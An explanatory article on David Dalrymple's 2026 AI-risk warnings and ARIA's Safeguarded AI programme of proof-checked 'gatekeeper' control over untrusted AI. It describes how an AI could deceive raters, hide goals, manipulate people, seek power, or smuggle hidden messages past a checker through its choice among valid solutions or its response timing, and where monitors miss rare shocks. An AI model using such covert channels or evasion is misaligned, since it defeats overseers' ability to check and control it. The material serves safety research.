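# David Dalrymple's January 2026 Warning on AI Safety and ARIA's Safeguarded AI Programme

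## January 2026: what Dalrymple told The Guardian

David Dalrymple is a computer scientist who works on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). He designed and directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme aimed to let people use powerful AI in settings such as electricity grids, with mathematical guarantees about what could go wrong. On 4 January 2026, The Guardian published an interview by Dan Milmo in which Dalrymple warned that the world might not have time to prepare for the risks of fast-improving AI. He handed the directorship to Nora Ammann that spring, and ARIA's web page for the programme now lists him as technical adviser.

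### The claims

Dalrymple's main worry was systems, not yet built, that could do everything people do to get things done in the world, and do it better. NDTV's *AI Advancing Too Fast?* quotes him as saying that such systems would outcompete people "in all of the domains that we need to be dominant in" to keep control of civilisation, society and the planet. By this argument, companies and governments could keep handing tasks to whatever does them best until few important decisions remained with people, even if nobody built a hostile machine. That last step is open to dispute, because owners and ministers already give orders to people more skilled than they are. Whether they could do the same with machines depends largely on whether the machines follow orders.

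Dalrymple said it was "not science fiction" to project that within five years machines would do most economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than people. That period ends in January 2031. His statement is weaker than a forecast because it calls the projection reasonable without giving it a probability. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) strengthened the claim by saying machines would "likely" do this work by then, while The Tribune's *What the UK-based researcher is warning about AI in about 5 years* weakened it by saying only that they would be able to.

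Storyboard18 reported that Dalrymple expected AI systems to automate a full day of research and development work by late 2026, the nearest of his deadlines. The Tribune explained that AI that does research can help design better AI, which then does more of the research, and that this loop may run faster than regulators or safety researchers can follow. The reports did not specify whether a day of work meant a single task that takes a skilled person a day or everything a researcher does in a day, including dead ends. They also gave no success rate, so it is unclear whether he expected the systems to finish such work half the time or almost always.

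Dalrymple also saw a gap between the public sector and AI companies in how well they understood coming breakthroughs. He worked for a public body himself, and in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from November, he said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected at that point. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date.) If a specialist with that job kept underestimating progress, officials with less time for the subject plausibly did too, though the reports of the January interview contain no evidence of what officials thought.

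According to Jamaica Gleaner's *Expert warns about the safety risks posed by AI* (2026), Dalrymple feared a "destabilisation of security and economy" if technical progress ran ahead of safety. He granted that destabilising progress might be good, as many people at the frontier hope, but he called it "very high risk" and said human civilisation was "on the whole sleepwalking into this transition".

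### "Given the economic pressure"

Dalrymple's comments on reliability bear most directly on his own programme. A reliable AI system, in this context, does what it is meant to do, without error or deception, in the cases that matter. "We can't assume these systems are reliable," Dalrymple said. The science needed to justify that assumption "is just not likely to materialise in time", he said, "given the economic pressure".

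Dalrymple expected companies to put AI to use before the science of making it reliable was ready. He did not say that the science was impossible, and he would have had little reason to spend years running a programme on guarantees if he thought so. The deadline comes from commercial incentives, so the same premises would support a more hopeful conclusion if companies had less reason to hurry or if safety research sped up.

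The weak point in the claim is its assumption that economic pressure works only against reliability. A company whose system keeps failing will lose customers, so competition gives it some reason to make the system reliable. That incentive is weakest for preventing rare failures and harm to people other than the buyer. Safety researchers tend to worry most about those failures, so a narrower version of the claim still holds.

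Dalrymple thought the remaining option was "to control and mitigate the downsides", which he said "we may be able to do in time". The quotation does not specify what control would involve. The Tribune described it as limits, safeguards and monitoring, but Dalrymple's own work suggests something more specific. In the November interview, he talked about power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet. He argued that general-purpose AI puts sophisticated cyberattacks within reach of more people, so part of protecting the public is to harden those systems.

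For years he had also had in mind a second kind of control, over the AI itself. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast from later in 2026, he said the concept of Safeguarded AI had been to treat unsafe AI "kind of like uranium", not to prove that some AI was safe. Engineers would put the AI in a containment vessel, have it produce software together with a proof that the software meets certain criteria, and take out only what passes. On this account, the January remark was less of a retreat than it sounds, because his programme had assumed from the start that the AI inside the vessel could not be trusted.

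### Testing and proof

All of Dalrymple's work draws on the difference between testing a system and proving something about it, which a very small program can illustrate. Suppose a program should remove the minus sign from a whole number, so that −5 becomes 5 and 7 stays 7. The result must never be negative. The computer stores whole numbers in 32 bits, which allows values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. A tester tries a million random numbers, and every result is correct.

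The program still has a bug. The lowest number in the range has no positive counterpart, because 2,147,483,648 is one too large to store. On a typical machine, the calculation wraps around and returns −2,147,483,648. Only one of about 4.3 billion possible inputs fails, so a million random tests have roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting it.

Someone who tries to prove the requirement runs into the fault straight away. There are two cases to go through:

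- If the number is zero or more, the program returns it unchanged, and the result is not negative.
- If the number is below zero, the program flips the sign, and the result is positive provided that it fits into 32 bits.

The proviso fails for exactly one number, so the proof won't work until the programmer handles that number, for instance by making the program reject it. The proof then holds for every input, without anyone having run the program.

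Formal verification applies this way of working to real systems. It means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a system meets a written requirement in every case that the model of the system covers. Dalrymple pointed out in November 2025 that requiring a proof also makes it harder for an AI system to cheat by tailoring its code to a set of tests, because it must show that the code is correct "for all cases – not just test cases".

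The definition contains two conditions, and the small program can fail both. The written requirement may be too loose. If it is only that the program never returns a negative number, a program that always returns 0 meets it. The model may also leave out something that matters. A proof based on school arithmetic, where numbers have no upper or lower limit, would succeed for the faulty program but be wrong about the machine it runs on.

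These difficulties grow with a large AI model. Its possible inputs include any text a person might type, so testers can only sample them, and nobody knows how to write "causes no serious harm" as precisely as "is never negative". An earlier version of the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, stated that existing methods "can't be relied upon empirically to ensure safety". A good test record is still evidence, but mostly about inputs like the ones the testers chose. It is much weaker evidence about an unusual situation, or about a system that behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

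### Dalrymple before ARIA

Dalrymple goes by davidad, his first name run together with his initials, and pronounces it "like Feliz Navidad". In his CV, he lists degrees in mathematics and computer science from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and a master's from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which he received at 16, the youngest person at the time to earn a graduate degree there. He began a doctorate in AI at MIT under Marvin Minsky and Gerald Sussman, and later one in biophysics at Harvard, but completed neither.

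In 2012 and 2013, Dalrymple coordinated laboratories at MIT, the University of California, San Francisco, and the University of Vienna that wanted to build a complete simulation of the nervous system of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. *David Dalrymple*, a profile by his former employer Protocol Labs, names the Google co-founder Larry Page and the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel as personal backers of the work. In 2014 he was a senior software engineer at Twitter, where he worked on the temporary storage system that served most of the site's traffic.

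He worked half-time at Protocol Labs from 2017 to 2023, where he co-invented Filecoin, a cryptocurrency built around a data storage network. His publications from that period include a 2017 report on "proof of replication", a method for a storage provider to prove that each promised copy of a file takes up its own physical space. Without such a proof, the provider could secretly keep only one copy. He later brought the same approach of asking an untrusted party for proof to his AI safety work at ARIA.

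He says he "caught up on AI safety" in 2015, during a summer fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. From 2021 he was a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He first worked there on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and whether any are true, aiming to align AI with moral truth if it exists. He then turned to an approach closer to safety engineering, which grew into Safeguarded AI. ARIA hired him as a programme director in 2023.

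### ARIA

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* created ARIA and allows it to do research itself or pay others to do it. ARIA is small, with 86 staff and 15 programmes at the end of March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which sponsors ARIA, planned to give it £184 million in 2025/26, rising to £400 million in 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). UK Research and Innovation, another public funder, had £8.8 billion in 2025/26.

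The government funds ARIA, but DSIT and ARIA's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) leaves decisions about which programmes to run to ARIA, "not ministers". People with relevant technical expertise decide which projects to fund. ARIA also decides what it publishes about its work and when. It is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, but it must name the recipients of its programme funding unless national security is at stake. Ministers keep some influence because the Secretary of State chose the first chief executive and appoints non-executive members of the board. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser also sits on the board.

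Each ARIA programme director designs a programme, picks the teams to fund and can redirect or stop their work. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) gives the usual appointment as three years, with a possible extension of two, and traces the arrangement to the US defence research agency DARPA. The deadline is meant to encourage bolder decisions. Dalrymple held the post for almost three years. He had wide freedom over research money but no power to regulate AI companies, so when he warned about commercial pressure in January 2026, he had no means of reducing it.

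### Reception

Other outlets soon repeated the interview, mostly by quoting it. NDTV, The Tribune, the Jamaica Gleaner and the trade publication DigiconAsia, in *UK AI expert warns of accelerating safety risks* (2026), all covered it, but none asked an AI company, a minister or another researcher to respond to Dalrymple's claims. NDTV and DigiconAsia did report test results from the AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates frontier models, alongside the claims. Researchers had been debating his plan for proof-based safety for well over a year, but this coverage did not examine his claims about speed and economic pressure as closely.

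Some outlets changed what Dalrymple had said. DigiconAsia's summary line described unchecked deployment as "risking civilization's control by late 2026, according to ARIA". Dalrymple gave that date for the automation of a day's research work, and he gave no date for a loss of control. He was also expressing his own view in an interview, and readers who took it for a public agency's finding would give it too much weight. The Tribune made a smaller attribution error when it credited Dalrymple with the figure that some AI skills double every eight months, which NDTV correctly attributed to the AI Security Institute.

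Newspapers also varied in how accurately they reported the qualifier about economic pressure. The Tribune listed the late arrival of the science and the pressure on companies as two separate points, which loses the link between them. The Jamaica Gleaner printed the whole sentence in an agency report that it ran under the heading "Stranger than Fiction".

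## 2022 to 2024: a plan to guarantee safety by mathematical proof

Dalrymple first sketched his containment vessel for AI in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a post he published online as davidad. He wanted an AI system that could help people "ethically end the acute risk period" without bringing catastrophic risks of its own. The acute risk period is, roughly, the time when somebody could build an AI powerful enough to wipe out or overpower humanity and nobody has a dependable defence. He called the post an early draft, and in March 2024 he added a note that his programme thesis for ARIA had largely replaced it. The post already contained most of the thesis's main ideas.

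### The Open Agency Architecture

The name comes from Eric Drexler, a colleague at Oxford who had proposed an "open agency model" of AI. Drexler observed that building a factory or developing a drug takes many skills over a long time, and that merging the planning, the decisions, the work and the auditing into "a single opaque process" would be costly. Dalrymple separated three jobs that one large neural network might otherwise do all at once:

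- learning a model of the world from scientific data, and finding out from people what they want
- planning with that model
- acting in real time

He cited as his precedent MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that also plans with a learned model. He guessed that it could still beat OpenAI's GPT-4 at Go, which suggested to him that a system with separate parts need not be weaker. Go is an easy case because its rules are short and everyone agrees who has won. His plan also required a model that people could understand, and he acknowledged that MuZero's developers had no such requirement.

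In the detailed version, AI services draft pieces of a mathematical model of the world, and people review them much as programmers review each other's code. Other AI services help people express their wishes in the model's formal language. Some of these services search for futures that meet every requirement so far but that people would hate, which exposes missing requirements. A learning algorithm then looks for a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation), and a simulator searches for ways the policy could go wrong. Finally, a bargaining procedure balances the interests of the people involved, and their representatives decide whether to use the policy.

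Dalrymple listed four hypotheses on which the plan rests:

- **Scientific sufficiency.** People can understand, in the way they understand existing science, a world model accurate enough to end the acute risk period.
- **Deontic sufficiency.** There is a readable list of things to avoid such that avoiding all of them makes human survival very likely.
- **Model-checking feasibility.** A computer can establish firm limits on how a trained policy will behave, and can do so soon enough for the people who matter to adopt the method.
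- **Time-bounded optimisation.** Developers can give an AI a task with a time limit, so that it has no reason to fix the future permanently.

He was "pretty confident" only of the last, though he called all four "quite plausible". If one of them turned out false, he expected people to notice before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is right if experts fail to write the model or the AI fails to find a proof, because then nothing is deployed. But if everyone approved a list of dangers that left one out, the proof would still succeed, and people would discover the gap only after deployment.

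### Why the AI stays in the box

In August 2023 Dalrymple published *A list of core AI safety problems*, which sets out how the plan would deal with 13 of them. Several entries explain why he preferred checking a powerful AI to trusting it.

A very capable AI could fool its supervisors. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, so the chatbots learn to produce what looks good to the raters, and a much cleverer system might earn good ratings for a harmful plan. Under Dalrymple's scheme, people instead audit the world model and the safety specification, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a computer checks the plan against both. He thought people could manage this because scientific principles and requirements are "vastly simpler than engineering blueprints". For example, a town councillor can understand that a bridge must carry 40 tonnes without following the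 stress calculations.

Another worry is that an AI picks up the wrong goals in training and hides them, or behaves badly in situations it has never met. In the comments under his 2022 post, davidad replied that a formal check would catch a bad policy in either case, because it covers the AI's behaviour in every situation in the world model.

The AI might also try to talk people into something. A commenter under the 2023 list raised the risk of AI-driven propaganda that makes everyone "effectively insane", an outcome that would be very hard to define formally. Dalrymple answered that the system would accept no argument from the powerful AI except that a proposed controller, combined with the world model, satisfies the specification. People would decide beforehand what they wanted, with help from assistants no smarter than themselves. He conceded that somebody could still misuse the system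 by adding a detailed model of how people react to language.

Dalrymple also wanted to limit the task itself. An AI that tries to make success as likely as possible can nearly always improve its chances a little by acquiring more power. He therefore proposed to cap the score at a reasonable probability of success, such as 98%, beyond which more power would not raise the score. He added a shutdown timer and a penalty for pushing the world away from the course it would have taken without the AI.

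A commenter under *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation that two other writers published in 2023, described the plan as putting the AI inside three boxes. The first is a shielded room for the computers, the second is an interface through which the AI can only submit proposals to the formal model, and the third is a formal check that proposals must pass before they come out. The commenter wrote that the AI inside "may be fully unaligned", because the plan aims for safety without needing the AI to have good aims. Safety therefore depends much less on the AI's training and much more on the people who write the model and the specification.

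### Guaranteed safe AI

By May 2024 the approach had well-known supporters. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined a family of methods that includes Dalrymple's plan and several similar ones. Its 17 authors included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. Nora Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple at ARIA, helped coordinate the work. At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark had discovered how much their plans had in common.

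Their case for theory starts with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Better materials presumably helped too, but testing finished bridges would not have been enough. Testing also depends on conditions staying the same. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a fault may do worse over the next million if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

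A guaranteed safe system, in the paper's formal definition, has four parts:

- A **policy** takes everything the AI has observed and done so far and returns probabilities for its next action.
- A **world model** takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI then observes.
- A **safety specification** takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, for instance the probability that someone comes to harm.
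- A **verifier** computes that number, or estimates it, or finds a limit that it cannot exceed.

The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls within a range that people have declared permissible. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally choose that range by collective deliberation.

The paper ranks versions of each of the last three parts by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Each part has its own scale, so Level 5 means something different for a world model than for a verifier.

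| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions hide in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Human judges go by intuition | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, compared with models that people made | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
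| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few manageable properties | Tests that fill a template at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks linking some concepts to reality | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None needed; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI writes the parts and people audit them all | Same search, using the AI's internal states too |
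| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, plus a measure of what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

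### The world model

A world model is a mathematical description of a system's surroundings, including what is uncertain about them. Without one, a verifier can check an AI's output but not its consequences. For example, the instruction "open valve 3" could be harmless or disastrous, depending on what is in the pipe.

The definition requires a set of probability distributions because people often don't know the odds. Suppose engineers believe that a storm will damage a power line on between 1% and 3% of winter days. With a single distribution they would have to pick one figure, but with a set they can keep the whole range, and the guarantee then has to hold at 3% as well as at 1%. Economists and philosophers call not knowing the odds Knightian uncertainty, as opposed to ordinary risk, such as a dice roll, where the odds are known.

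A larger set of models is more likely to contain the truth, but it makes proofs harder to find because a policy must be safe under every model in the set. A commenter on the 2022 post, who tried to summarise Dalrymple's plan, described the hope that at least one model in the set would expose any trick a hostile AI might attempt, while the set stayed narrow enough for sensible policies to pass. The commenter thought that much of the difficulty lies in finding such a set, and that a small working example should be possible if the idea is sound.

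People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that was both readable and very accurate, because such a model would itself amount to a human-level AI. They suggested listing what people might do, without probabilities, and requiring safety in every case. For example, a self-driving car would have to be safe whether a pedestrian stepped into the road or stayed on the pavement. This keeps the model simple, but the car may have to drive very slowly past every bus stop in case someone steps out.

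The paper gives two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately. The first is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate prediction must be possible wherever the danger exists. This is a good argument that accurate models can exist, but it gives less reason to think that people could read them, as critics soon pointed out. The second reply is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and using a world model at least means writing them down.

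A model can also include an allowance for its own errors. If it is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a policy proven safe over those steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million for each second, this lower bound is about 99.6% over an hour, but somebody still has to justify that value of ε.

### The safety specification

Engineers routinely write specifications for aircraft controllers and robots. "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Developers could instead measure something simpler that usually accompanies harm, but an AI may learn to improve the measurement without reducing the harm. If a grid company judged an AI by the number of customer complaints, for example, the AI could score well by making it harder to complain.

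The paper's appendix offers a starting definition of harm, under which an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than some default and an alternative would have left them better off. Whether something counts as harm can therefore depend on the default chosen. For example, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter if the default is to tip, but not if the default is no tip. Choosing a default is not a mathematical question, which is one reason the authors wanted people outside the AI companies to be able to read and dispute specifications.

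ARIA's 2024 programme thesis gives an example of a complete specification: the probability that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing must be below one in 10,000. The rule excludes harm from a blackout that would have happened anyway. An AI that prevented a hundred injuries but caused a new one would still count as having done harm.

Sometimes a specification for a whole system is easier to write than one for its parts. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in a camera image, but "the car does not hit anyone" is fairly easy to state in terms of positions and speeds. Dalrymple and colleagues also pointed to narrow properties that would be immediately useful, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. These properties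 belong at Level 3 and do not require a definition of harm.

### The verifier

The paper requires a verifier at Level 8, 9 or 10 for strong guarantees. A Level 8 verifier also measures how much remains unchecked. If a tester ran the minus-sign program on its possible inputs in order, a million tests would leave 99.98% of them unchecked. That figure is a kind of guarantee, though a poor one. A Level 9 verifier finds an upper limit on the probability of failure. This limit is zero if the verifier can prove that the system never fails.

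In 2024, proofs of this kind required highly specialised work even for simple software. The authors expected AI to take over much of that work. They proposed training a system only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the outside world and have few ways to affect it.

Nobody has to trust or even understand this system, because proofs are much easier to check than to find. Someone who wants to show that 8,633 is not prime may have to try many divisors before finding that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Anyone else can confirm it with a single multiplication, whoever supplied the two numbers. A proof certificate is the same kind of evidence. According to the paper, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof, so people need to understand only those lines. That is why the paper treats Level 9 as sufficient where a formal proof exists, even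 if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

### The gatekeeper

Safeguarded AI was ARIA's version of this approach. The gatekeeper is the arrangement by which people use an AI's output only after it has passed a formal check, and ARIA compared the guarantees it hoped for with those that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The 2024 thesis describes a process with these steps:

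1. Experts write the world model and the specification with the help of AI assistants of roughly human ability, and people review every change.
2. A more powerful AI, perhaps far beyond human ability, trains a controller for the task and searches for a certificate that the controller meets the specification.
3. A proof checker, which programmers have formally verified in turn, tests the certificate. If it finds a fault, it returns an error message or a counterexample, and the AI tries again.
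4. Representatives of the people affected decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.
5. The controller goes to work, while a monitor compares incoming data with the world model and a backup controller stands by.

The powerful AI stays in the box, and only the controller it produces comes out. Dalrymple expected this controller to be a much smaller neural network. The proof is about the controller, so people don't have to prove anything about the huge model that produced it, which would be far harder. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the certificates as efficiently checkable arguments about a controller combined with a world model. If either changes, the system needs a new certificate.

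An AI that could corrupt the checker could get anything past it, so Dalrymple proposed keeping the checker small and proving it correct by hand in an interactive theorem prover, a program people use to build proofs step by step. He also wanted the computers around it to be formally verified, and cited HACMS, a US military research project, as evidence that people can build isolation software that resists hacking.

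### A toy electricity grid

ARIA's thesis lists electricity grids first among possible demonstrations. The following grid is far simpler than any real one, but its safety certificate is a kind that researchers use.

A British grid aims to keep its alternating current at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. Let x be the deviation from this target. Without any control, the deviation would carry over from each second to the next, and random changes in supply and demand would add a disturbance w. An untrusted AI proposes a controller that removes half the deviation every second, so that the deviation a second later, x′, is

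x′ = 0.5x + w

In the world model, w has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.001 Hz, whatever has happened before. A deviation of 0.5 Hz or more in either direction is unsafe. Suppose the specification allows at most a 2% chance of an unsafe moment within an hour that starts at x = 0.

As its certificate, the AI supplies the formula V(x) = x²/0.25. This gives every deviation a danger score, which is 0 on target, 0.04 at 0.1 Hz and 1 at the edge of the unsafe zone. The checker has to confirm three facts:

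- The score is never negative. This is true of any square.
- The score is at least 1 whenever the grid is unsafe. At 0.5 Hz it is 0.25/0.25 = 1, and further out it is higher.
- On average, the score rises by at most 0.000004 in a second.

The last fact follows from expanding the square of 0.5x + w, which gives 0.25x² + xw + w². The xw term averages to zero because w does, and w² averages 0.001², or 0.000001. Dividing by 0.25 gives an expected new score of x² + 0.000004. The old score was 4x², which is never less than x², so the expected rise is at most 0.000004.

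*Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani, 2018) gives the theorem that turns these facts into a guarantee. The chance of reaching the unsafe zone within a given number of steps is at most the starting score plus the number of steps times the greatest expected rise per step. Here the bound is 0 + 3,600 × 0.000004 = 0.0144, or 1.44%. The specification allows 2%, so the checker accepts the certificate.

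An example with 10,000 such hours shows why the theorem is true. Each hour's score is frozen as soon as it reaches 1. The average score at the end is at most 0.0144, so the scores total at most about 144. Every unsafe hour adds at least 1 to that total and no hour adds less than 0, so on average at most about 144 of the 10,000 hours can have become unsafe.

Earlier certificates of this type required that the expected score never rise, which is impossible in the toy grid because the score is 0 on target and any disturbance raises it. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) describes how researchers later allowed the score to grow by a controlled amount, though the guarantee then covers only a limited time. The toy guarantee runs out after about 69 hours, when the limit passes 100%.

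The limit of 1.44% can barely be improved without further assumptions. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) gives a sharper formula that also uses the controller's pull back towards the target, but it lowers the limit only to 1.43%. The model fixes only the mean and standard deviation of the disturbances, so the limit has to cover rare, large jumps. If the disturbances followed a bell curve, the deviation would stay within a few thousandths of a hertz. But suppose w is nearly always exactly zero and jumps by 0.5 Hz, up or down, in an average of four seconds out of every million. Its standard deviation is still 0.001 Hz, and the chance of an unsafe hour is 1.43%, so no proof from the same assumptions could establish a lower limit. Even a better controller could not meet ARIA's example limit of one in 10,000,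 because a jump of 0.5 Hz reaches the unsafe zone in at least one direction whatever the controller has done beforehand. Meeting that limit would take a world model with more information about the disturbances.

If the true standard deviation is 0.01 Hz, ten times what the model assumes, the expected rise per second becomes 0.0004 and the same sum gives 1.44. Since no probability exceeds 1, this guarantees nothing. The formula from Santoyo and colleagues gives about 76%, which is hardly more useful. The grid may still be safe, because bell-curve disturbances of this size would produce deviations of only a few hundredths of a hertz, but this certificate cannot prove that it is.

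If the engineers know the correct value and put 0.01 Hz into the world model, the checker rejects the certificate and nobody is harmed. If they put in 0.001 Hz by mistake, the checker accepts the certificate, and the guarantee is worthless even though every line of the proof is correct.

Real controllers are often neural networks, for which nobody could guess a formula as simple as x²/0.25. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained neural network controllers together with their certificates. Their danger score starts at 1 or less, must exceed some higher number before the system can become unsafe, and falls on average at every step until the system reaches its goal. If that number is 20, the same averaging argument as before shows that the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 20. They tested the method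 in a simulation of nine rooms with random disturbances, splitting the route into shorter stretches, each with its own controller. The experiment was tiny compared with a national grid, and the method requires an exact description of how the system moves, which people have to supply in ARIA's scheme.

### When the world leaves the model

The monitor is meant to catch the error if the engineers wrote down the wrong number. ARIA's thesis calls for constant checks on whether incoming data fit the world model, especially the claims the proof relies on. In the toy grid, the monitor would calculate w from each second's reading. If the disturbances were ten times too large and followed a bell curve, their squares would be about a hundred times too large on average, and the monitor would detect the error within a minute. Monitoring is good at catching steady errors like this one but poor at catching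 rare shocks. If the grid were quiet for days and then its frequency jumped by 0.5 Hz, the monitor would give no warning of the jump.

Switching off the controller of a moving car or a power grid when the alarm goes off would be unsafe, so Dalrymple and colleagues called for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system into a safe state. In their self-driving example, the backup has weaker guarantees than the main controller, but those guarantees also depend on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. This matters because the backup takes over when the main model has just failed, and a backup that relied on the same model would have the same errors.

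The thesis describes a stricter arrangement for controllers that are too complicated to verify in advance. Before every action, a fast verifier has to show that the backup could very probably still rescue the system afterwards. If it cannot show this, or runs out of time, the backup takes over at once, because the check before the previous action has already shown that it can very probably rescue the system from there. A car's controller could use any driving strategy, however complicated, as long as the car never went too fast for the simple backup to stop it before a bend. The verifier still needs a model of the road and the brakes, but a much smaller one than the controller needs to drive well.

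### The bet on cooperation

Dalrymple hoped to change how powerful AI is deployed, as well as how engineers run a grid. The second version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* sums up the original aim as building consensus that powerful AI "should only deploy through verifiable 'gatekeeper' frameworks". A successful demonstration would show companies and governments that they could have much of the benefit of AI without the worst of the risk.

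The 2024 thesis supports this hope with a simplified model from game theory. Each player decides whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the acute risk period is over. If that period lasts less than 15 years, and the guarded systems deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI during it, the players can reach an agreement that none of them gains by breaking. Proof certificates would help rivals keep such an agreement, since each could check the other's certificates without trusting the other. Dalrymple and colleagues compared this to nuclear treaties, which some countries ratified partly because they could verify each other's compliance.

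ARIA called this its "most aspirational" account of how the programme might matter, and said that success in any one of the three technical areas would be valuable by itself. The larger hope needed fifteen years from the thesis, until early 2039. In January 2026, Dalrymple thought that machines might be doing most economically valuable work by early 2031, eight years sooner.

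## 2024 and 2025: objections to the plan, and the replies

Some critics doubted that Dalrymple's plan could work, however much time it had. Nora Ammann answered their objections one by one in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), about a year before she took over the programme. She considered two critiques the most substantive: *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, and *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay by Andrew Dickson. Hatfield-Dodds had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their 2024 paper, and they had offered him co-authorship. Ammann argued that the approach deserved serious investment, but did not claim that it would succeed.

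### What the proofs are about

Part of the dispute comes from confusing the claim that an AI is safe with the claim that something it made, such as a controller for a power grid, meets a written requirement. Hatfield-Dodds argued that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are "completely intractable to reason about". Ammann largely agreed, and replied that nobody was proposing proofs about large AI models. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, also doubted that such proofs would be practical for the networks behind today's chatbots. He wanted to check an AI's outputs before they could affect the world.

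The wording of the 2024 paper had encouraged the confusion. Dalrymple and colleagues promise in the abstract a certificate that "the AI satisfies the safety specification", and they write "the AI (or the AI's output)" only later. The difference matters because a proof about a controller does not establish anything about the aims of the AI that designed it. People are protected only as long as that AI can affect the world solely through outputs that have been checked. If a company also lets it answer emails or browse the internet, the proof does not cover what it does there. Ammann herself thought the approach unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

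Even a correct solution could carry a hidden message. If 1,024 controllers meet the specification, the AI can send 10 bits of information by choosing among them (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then send only one bit, by submitting the solution or declining to. Where that is too strict, engineers could limit how much information the choice can carry. Uniqueness suits questions with one right answer, but nearly any program can be rewritten without changing what it does, so programmers would first have to agree on a standard form. One commenter added that an AI could signal by how long it took to answer. Another, who generally liked formal verification, asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain possible under such limits. Ammann's post gives no figure.

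Dickson also objected to how much advocates promised, writing that most believed they could guarantee "failure rates of 0%" for complex AI software in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the 2024 paper does not rely on such a guarantee, because a specification can allow some probability of harm. He was right about that paper. Dickson's description better fits an earlier one, in which Omohundro and Max Tegmark argued for AI that provably never lies or escapes.

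### Is any model good enough?

Dickson's main objection was that a proof covers a model of the world, and models leave things out. Engineers verified that the onboard software of NASA's Perseverance lander would run as designed, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, which a short circuit could still have ruined. He thought guarantees about physical events would need detailed data on starting conditions and would hold for short periods at best.

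Ammann replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. If it gives only an upper limit of 50 for a temperature, it is correct whether the true temperature is 20 or 49. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything that can happen and perhaps much that cannot. It can also leave unknown starting conditions unspecified. She limited the plan to AI that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This limit is sensible because an AI that could do so might act in ways that no existing model allows for.

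In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound models with useful content were feasible. A model in which anything may happen is sound, but nobody can prove anything useful with it. His objection is too strong for some machines, since engineers already write adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, as Dalrymple and colleagues had noted. Hatfield-Dodds also thought that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. But the guarantee was always conditional on the model, and the monitor checks that condition, so his remark is a better argument against the word "guaranteed" than against monitoring.

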